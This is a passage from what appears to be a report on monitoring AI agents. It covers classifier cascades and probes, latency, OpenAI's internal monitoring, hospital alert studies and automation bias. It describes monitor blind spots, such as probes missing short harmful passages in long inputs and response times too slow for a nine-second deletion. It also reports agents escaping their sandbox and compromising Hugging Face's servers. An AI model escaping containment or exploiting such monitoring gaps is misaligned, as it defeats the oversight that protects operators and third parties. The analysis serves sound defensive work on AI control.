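If the fast check takes 0.3 seconds, the slow one takes 5 seconds, and q, the share of actions sent on to the slow check, is 8.5%, the mean delay is 0.725 seconds per action. An agent that takes 700 actions one after another then waits about 8.5 minutes, compared with 58 minutes if every action gets only the slow check. These times are illustrative, but two-stage checks are common. Claude Code's automatic check has two stages, and *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar system at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast models filter out obvious cases before a language model scores the rest.

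The saving goes almost entirely to harmless actions. An action that reaches the second stage waits 5.3 seconds, slightly longer than if the slow check had run alone. This hardly matters for a gate, but an asynchronous monitor has to catch a harmful action while it is running. Harmful actions are the most likely to need both stages, so a cascade of this kind doesn't make the alert any earlier.

The first stage also limits what the whole cascade can catch. If it flags 95% of harmful actions and the second stage confirms 90% of those, the overall recall is 85.5%, and a better second stage can't raise it above 95%. The second stage reduces false positives. If the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.4%. The first stage should therefore flag generously and leave the second to filter out harmless actions.

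Cunningham and colleagues measured how much computing this saves in their systems, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figures below show computing use relative to the oldest system.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
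| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two language-model classifiers, the first was about a third of the size of the second and sent it roughly 10% of traffic. The first still used about 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final score combined the scores from both. The combination worked better than either alone, partly because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

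The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused without refusing it. That is at most 500 wrongful refusals per million queries, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with 0.38% for the system described in 2025, but their table shows a smaller improvement, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clear gain is that it uses less computation. None of these figures measures delay in seconds.

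*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied Google DeepMind probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade with two thresholds passes requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores at once, and sends those in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blatant cases don't have to wait for the language model, because the probe alone can decide them.

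When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either one alone. One such cascade did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for lower cost than for better accuracy. In calculating the error rate, Kramár and colleagues weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

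The false positives were unevenly spread. On its own, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Flash alone wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions. If either acted as a gate, most users would rarely be stopped, but a professional network defender might be stopped every day. This difference is not visible in an average refusal rate, so a team should estimate the harm of wrongful stops separately for the people most likely to be stopped.

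Fast checks can also fail on long inputs. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. The selected probe instead scored each input by its most suspicious stretch of ten tokens and missed 3%. An agent's record of its work can run to hundreds of pages, so good results on short prompts are weak evidence that a probe would perform well on such records.

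#### A cheap check after the answer

Some checks take little compute but run only after the model has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. Because the conversation is still in the model's working memory, the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

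The method can't withhold an answer the user has already received, but it is useful against harm that builds up over many conversations, such as a hacking campaign, because the company can still intervene. Each assessment includes a priority score to help reviewers decide what to read first.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI monitors its own agents asynchronously, so they keep working while the monitor reviews their work. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes the March 2026 version, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its highest reasoning effort, reviewed the work of internal coding agents. Over five months it covered tens of millions of tasks and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly.

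The more serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for an intrusion that takes days, provided the reviewer acts, but it would have been about 200 times too slow for the nine-second deletion.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitors page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, an agent could continue indefinitely if the reviewer was unsure. The new rule limits the human response time as long as someone answers the page.

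Pausing a job also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a person. That would remove the half hour a person takes, but the shutdown could still take 35 seconds, which is too slow to prevent the nine-second deletion.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the October 2026 version of the company's monitoring system. Activity passes through activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, in that order, before people respond. The early layers use little compute and the later ones use more.

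OpenAI tested the system on records of earlier incidents, and it flagged 79.6% of them as urgent. A 30-minute deadline for urgent alerts would not cover the other one in five or so, though the system may have flagged some of those at a lower priority.

Whether a warning is fast enough depends on which harm it is supposed to prevent. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they compromised Hugging Face. If the responders had used their full 30 minutes and the halt had taken another 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped about an hour after the escape and more than 29 hours before the compromise. The alert would still have come too late to prevent the escape itself.

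The replay probably overstates the system's performance. After the incident, OpenAI used its investigation's findings to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behavior, and the next intrusion may look different. In July the monitors were not running on these evaluations. The security alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation came on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's timeline for that day next lists the agents gaining administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters, followed by the first steps to stop the evaluations.

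In late May, people had already seen the warning signs, so a faster monitor would not have solved the problem. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

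## What hospital alerts show about warnings and hard stops

Hospitals have been testing warnings and blocks on trained professionals since the 1990s, mostly in the software doctors use to order drugs. Before an order goes to the pharmacy, the software compares the drug and dose with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and shows an alert if a rule matches. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. The software can respond with a side note, an interruptive alert or a hard stop.

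These alerts are often wrong, partly because the rules use only some of what the doctor knows. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports precision between 8% and 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. The best results came from alerts that used the patient's other illnesses or test results. One study ran two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its alerts to the patient's record raised 93% fewer alerts and had better recall, a combination that a stricter threshold can't achieve.

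### Side notes compared with interruptions

A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested the same alert in two formats. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, used a statistical model to estimate each neurology patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the system randomly chose one of the formats. The first was a side note with the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel already on the clinician's screen, and hovering over it opened the full alert. The second, an interruptive version, showed the same note but also opened the full alert automatically. The trial covered 561 patients and 596 encounters.

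Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of encounters with the interruptive pop-up and 4% of those with the side note. The system assigned a format to each encounter, so a clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and a side note for the next. Some may have started to treat the lack of a pop-up as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would exaggerate the gap. But a tenfold difference is hard to explain unless clinicians usually missed or ignored the side note.

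Clinicians responded to the pop-up 121 times by choosing to assess the patient, but only 63 of those responses led to a documented assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, but a hospital that measured the heed rate by clicks could overestimate it by almost a factor of two. The records contained an assessment in 22% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% of those with the side note. In the same clinics a year earlier, without either alert, the records contained an assessment in 8% of comparable encounters, so the side note probably achieved very little.

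The trial can't show whether the extra assessments prevented suicide attempts, because the records contained no attempts in either group during the following 30 days. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated these patients' risk, or attempts occurred that didn't appear in the medical center's records. If the model overestimated the risk, the interruptive alert got clinicians to act on a poor prediction.

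In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues watched 12 hospital clinicians use a pop-up and a sidebar version of an alert that recommended a heart-failure drug. Seven did not quickly notice the sidebar version, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up, so knowing about the alert did not reliably help them find it.

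The clinicians noticed the pop-up but disliked being interrupted, and some paid little attention to what it said. One described the usual response to frequent pop-ups as "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss". Preferences also depended on the clinician's job. A second-year resident who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day preferred the side note, while a first-year resident who entered most of the orders found the pop-up more useful. Some clinicians suggested a side note that turns into a pop-up if nobody has opened it by the end of the day. That could work for a heart-failure drug that can wait until evening, but not for an order that takes effect within minutes.

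Side notes sometimes work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell and colleagues, 2025), a review of 69 studies, found four that tested only passive alerts, and all four reported better prescribing. None of the four was a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the improvement. The AHRQ review also describes a randomised outpatient trial in which interruptive alerts were not clearly better than advice doctors had to ask for. A side note is most likely to help someone who has a routine for reading it.

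### Warnings that clinicians can override

Clinicians override most of the alerts that they are free to override. The override rates in the AHRQ review range from 46% to 96%, and an older estimate that Bell and colleagues quote is nearly the same, at 49% to 96%. Many of these overrides are justified. A patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the patient's blood. When researchers judged individual overrides, the share that they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% between studies and varied with the type of alert:

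| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Drug or dose risky with poor kidney function | 27% to 88% |

A hospital can't infer the heed rate from the override rate. Suppose its software raises 1,000 alerts, 300 of them correct, and doctors override 800. If the 200 alerts they accept are all correct, they heed 200 of the 300 correct alerts, or 67%. If those 200 are all false alarms, the heed rate is zero. The override rate is 80% in both cases, so someone has to examine a sample of the overrides. This is worth doing because patients suffered more drug-related injuries after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones, according to the AHRQ review.

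Doctors ignore many alerts, even though a typical hospital alert is 10 to 20 times as likely to be right as a flag in the million-action example. A team that expects people to heed flags from such a monitor as often as doctors heed hospital alerts is probably being optimistic.

#### What wears attention down

In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload from too much work or too many uninformative alerts. The other was that clinicians gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times.

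Each additional reminder in a visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, so three extra reminders would cut it by about two-thirds if the pattern held. The number of patients that clinicians saw made no clear difference to how often they accepted alerts. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year, and acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated reminders. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

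The study only observed ordinary practice. Patients who trigger many alerts are usually sicker, and their doctors may have better reasons to override. But if the pattern is causal, a daily limit on alerts isn't targeted enough. A hospital should first stop repeating alerts about things the doctor has already considered for that patient, and then reduce the number of alerts in a single visit. A fatigue curve based only on the running total of alerts, like the one Turan assumed, leaves out the effects of repetition and of many alerts in one visit.

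### Better orders and healthier patients

Most alert studies measure what clinicians order, and most of them find an improvement. Bell and colleagues report better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, or 84%. The share was 89% among studies that compared periods before and after a change or followed a trend over time, but only 62% among randomised trials. Journals may also be less likely to publish disappointing results.

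An alert's purpose also seems to affect how well it works. Where Bell and colleagues could isolate one type of alert, all four studies on allergies and six of seven on dose ranges reported better prescribing, compared with five of ten on drug interactions. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of primary care, found favorable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts against unnecessary tests and treatments. A tenfold overdose is usually a slip that the doctor is glad to correct, but a doctor may order an unnecessary antibiotic on purpose, and the warning then has to change the doctor's mind.

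There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. Only 11 of Bell and colleagues' 69 studies reported them, and seven of those found a benefit. In one of the seven, a randomised trial of alerts tailored to intensive care, patients spent less time in the unit. But in another study, an alert designed to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart surgery changed prescribing as intended, and surgical infections then rose, though the study's authors considered the rate acceptable.

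Perry Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerting clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, improved patient outcomes. In their randomised trial of 6,030 patients at six US hospitals, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those receiving usual care.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. These hospitals treated a small minority of the patients in the study, and a difference in one subgroup can arise by chance, so the finding does not establish that the alert caused any deaths. But it does make it unsafe to assume that a warning is harmless because people can ignore it. The alert named a condition without identifying a mistaken order, so clinicians had to work out what to change, and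 some may have stopped a treatment that the patient needed.

### Hard stops

Emily Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of hard stops, which are alerts that either prevent an action completely or require a third party to lift the block. Hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. The review also found harms, including delays to care, additional alerts, and clinicians working around the blocks. The AHRQ review adds burnout to the possible harms, but rates the evidence for it as very low.

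Some hard stops require a missing step but still allow the treatment. For example, chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B, so patients should have a blood test first, and a doctor can satisfy the hard stop by ordering that test. AHRQ's review describes a study in which 99.3% of patients were tested with a hard stop in place, compared with 40.2% without it. More patients also received preventive drugs, and fewer had severe flare-ups of liver disease.

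#### The warfarin trial

Blocking the treatment itself can be more dangerous. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop for prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which pharmacists intervened. The alert blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already receiving the other, and overriding it usually meant calling the pharmacy.

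According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians wrote about 8,800 prescriptions for either drug, and 342 triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. The AHRQ review describes an earlier randomised trial in which a soft stop on another drug that is risky with warfarin had no clear effect.

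After six months, the university's review board ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed an antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the stop "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people".

The hard-stop group received 194 of the alerts. If its clinicians had responded like the control group, they would have gone ahead with about 85 more orders. With four known delays, that is one delay for roughly every 21 orders the block prevented. The block therefore did more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have injured a patient about as badly as the delays did. The trial did not count bleeding, so its results can't show whether that many would have. Four delays are also too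 few for a precise estimate, and the researchers may have missed less obvious ones.

The trial would have looked like a success if the review board had not paid attention to individual patients. The fourfold improvement in the desired response includes doctors who gave up on an order that their patient needed. Counting refusals as prevented harm has the same flaw for a gate on an AI agent as for prescribing software.

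HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports Strom's view that hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, where there is no alternative. Strom's example was isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. Doctors mainly use isotretinoin for severe acne, and treatment for that can wait, so a wrongful refusal does little harm compared with the harm a correct one might prevent. The antibiotic in the trial was different because some patients needed it immediately.

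### AI Consult in Kenya

Rules like these cover only problems that someone has anticipated. A language model can read the whole record of a visit and flag possible errors in the diagnosis as well as the prescription. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses one in its AI Consult tool. It relies mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat patients without a doctor present. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer, Njeri, who heard a possible sign of a heart defect in an infant. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed the defect.

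#### The design

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colors, with a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, even if they then leave everything unchanged. In this report's terms, yellow is a side note and red is a soft stop.

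Penda reached this design after several failures. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to request advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. An early version of the new design showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green check mark.

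Testing also revealed an alert loop. Acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of the section the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert about unfinished notes. Separately, the model raised too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have required clinicians to work differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold for missing history and kept the strict one for missing vital signs.

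#### Errors in nearly 40,000 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians at random in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, but most of the improvement came after the first month:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
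|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician had the tool. For clinicians without it, the software ran the checks but hid the results. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

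Penda also fixed technical problems during the first month, including slow responses, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the model and the basic design of the alerts stayed the same. If people heed few alerts soon after launch, the reason may therefore be partly how the organisation introduced the monitor. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved for a while and then slipped back, so coaching did not have a lasting effect on everyone.

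Clinicians also learned from the alerts, which suggests that a good warning can reduce future errors as well as catch the present one. At the start, about 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert on the first check of at least one section. By the end, that share had fallen to 35%, with no similar decline among the other clinicians.

The model's colors were an imperfect guide to errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment color was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. Error rates for the choice of tests did not clearly differ by color. Some of the mismatch comes from the physicians, who often disagreed among themselves, but a clinician who takes green as proof that the plan is sound will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to look for independent results.

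The warnings also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, so preventing each one took very roughly 47 minutes of clinicians' time, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time.

Two deaths show the limits of a warning. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The tool's checks, hidden from the clinician, had raised several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The model had recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

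#### Harmful advice and patient outcomes

A warning can also introduce a mistake. Penda's own audit of 99 outputs from the first version of AI Consult found nothing unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a larger review of the tool's use between July and September 2024. Physicians examined 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, a sample of 99 would almost always contain at least one, so the reviewers probably used different standards or the tool's performance had changed.

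Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool led clinicians to eliminate a risk that was in their first draft. Clinicians' freedom to reject advice was therefore a weak safeguard against bad advice. Experiments on wrong advice examine this problem more directly.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about patients, from a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences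 between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, even though independent experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool and learned from it. This time, nobody coached clinicians or gave them incentives to respond to the alerts. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time the tool took in the earlier study may not be inevitable.

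Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of the advice mostly or fully safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. That 23% is far lower than the override rate among doctors who use ordinary prescribing software. Yet the experts considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions justified. Clinicians had followed the advice at least partly in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions, so counting overrides alone would have missed most of the poor responses.

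### Applying the hospital evidence to AI agents

The clinicians in these studies had professional training and had usually seen the patient. A doctor who overrides a drug interaction alert may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. In that case, the override is based on better information than the alert.

The supervisor of an AI agent is in a weaker position than a clinician who overrides a hospital alert. The agent may have read 200 files before proposing to delete a table, and the supervisor may have read none of them. The agent can explain its proposal, and its explanation may include a fact that the monitor missed. But an agent that has mistaken customer orders for test data will say that the table contains test data, so the supervisor should check the table before overriding the monitor. The high share of justified overrides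 in hospitals is therefore a poor guide to how often supervisors will be right when they overrule a monitor.

Harm from hard stops in hospitals is weak evidence against automatically blocking a coding agent from deleting a database, because after a wrongful refusal the agent often only has to retry. The evidence applies more directly when someone is waiting for the agent's action, such as restoring a hospital's failed server or releasing a payment that a family needs for rent. A gate on such actions needs a quick way for someone else to lift the refusal, and the team should count the delays it causes as well as the mistakes it blocks.

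Supervisors of AI agents will probably ignore side notes too, and the problem may be worse than it was in hospitals. Vanderbilt's clinicians mostly did not respond to a note even though it was about the patient they were seeing and they had time to act during the visit. A supervisor running several agents has less reason to be looking at the panel where a note appears. Side notes are reasonable for findings that someone will review on a schedule.

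Repeated alerts are also likely to matter. An agent whose command is refused may try a slightly different version, and a monitor that reports each attempt separately will soon fill the supervisor's screen. Grouping the attempts into one alert that shows a count and the latest command would avoid much of this. The count is also useful because a tenth attempt at the same deletion suggests a different problem from the first.

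Penda's clinicians made fewer mistakes after weeks of alerts, but an agent may begin its next task with no memory of the last refusal. Unless its developers change its instructions, permissions or training, the monitor will keep catching the same mistake, and the people who read its alerts will keep seeing it.

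## How advice changes the person who receives it

People who read a monitor's alerts every day change how they work, even if the agent does not. An engineer who receives advisory flags may make errors of commission, by acting on wrong flags, and errors of omission, by assuming that unflagged actions are safe. An engineer who makes that assumption catches less of what the monitor misses. The company may therefore gain less from the monitor than it would expect from the monitor's recall if the engineer kept checking the agent's actions as before.

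### Simulated flights with a fallible aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both errors. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and the map were always right.

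Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test of an aid that missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

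The aid still helped on average. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer right among the 12 that it got wrong. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about 20% of events would do more harm than good, assuming that people did not become more careful as failures became more common.

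The same effect can cancel out the benefit of a weak monitor. Suppose an engineer working alone notices half of an agent's harmful actions. The company adds a monitor that flags 40% of the harmful actions, and the engineer heeds 80% of those flags. If the engineer checks unflagged actions as carefully as before, the share of harmful actions stopped rises from 50% to 62%. If the absence of a flag reduces that checking as much as it did in Skitka's experiment, the engineer catches only about 31% of the unflagged harmful actions, and the total stays at about 50%. With a monitor that flags 83% of the harmful actions, the total would still rise to about 72% despite the reduced checking.

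### How people respond to alarms and to silence

Human factors researchers call the habits behind these errors compliance and reliance. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back while it is silent. A person whose only information is the alarm should base compliance on its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, and reliance on the share of unflagged actions that are harmless.

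For a monitor that looks for rare harm, these two figures can be very different. In the million-action example, only 2% of flagged actions and about one in 59,000 unflagged actions are harmful. A supervisor who learns from experience will therefore tend to dismiss the flags and ignore everything else, which leaves all the actions unchecked even though each habit is reasonable given the monitor's record.

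In practice, people only partly adjust to how informative a warning is. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer gave students a warning light for a task that resembled controlling a production process, and varied how informative the light was. The students adapted somewhat, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses affected only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, likewise found that an alarm's precision affected how people responded to its silence. A supervisor who has seen many false alarms may therefore ignore flags and also spend more time checking unflagged actions. The extra checking can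 catch some harm that the monitor missed, but it takes time from other work, and monitors are often installed to save time.

Misses are also harder to learn from than false alarms. An engineer who opens a flagged table and finds test data knows at once that the flag was wrong, but a missed deletion may be discovered weeks later or never. Supervisors of real agents therefore probably trust a monitor's silence more than they would if they knew about every miss.

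### Limits of training and experience

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams.

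They attribute complacency and much of automation bias to attention. A busy person pays less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling. A supervisor who runs four agents while answering email works under the conditions that produce complacency.

One of Skitka's later experiments suggests that training can make people less likely to follow wrong instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who received the usual training followed 3.8 of the wrong instructions on average, while those who also learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6. The extra training did not reduce errors of omission. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen had a clear effect on either kind of error.

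Pairs of students did no better than students working alone, even though both members were responsible for watching the instruments. Asking a second engineer to watch the same panel may therefore add little protection. Someone with different information, such as the database owner, may be more useful.

Professional experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

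| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so it overstates the damage if right suggestions improved the ratings. But all the radiologists could see the mammogram, while a supervisor who sees only the monitor's verdict and one line of code has less information to judge by.

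### Faulty advice from language models

A review at Penda Health's clinics found that more than half of AI Consult's harmful recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes, but it could not show what the clinicians would have written without the tool. Experiments can come closer to showing how advice changes people's decisions by giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

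Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set in which half the recommendations were wrong scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, so it was probably about 28 points on the cases with wrong recommendations. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted it.

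The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect correct advice that the second group did not get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare accuracy with and without AI help. Wrong AI recommendations lowered the professionals' accuracy significantly below their unaided level.

People may respond this way to advice from humans as well as machines. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong diagnostic advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. Replacing a monitor with a human adviser therefore might not solve the problem.

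In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also recorded what physicians thought before they saw the advice. The 46 participants, mostly dermatologists, each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the response and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

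CORA therefore helped overall, but the average doesn't separate out the cases that matter most for a safety check, those in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of these 48 cases (35%).

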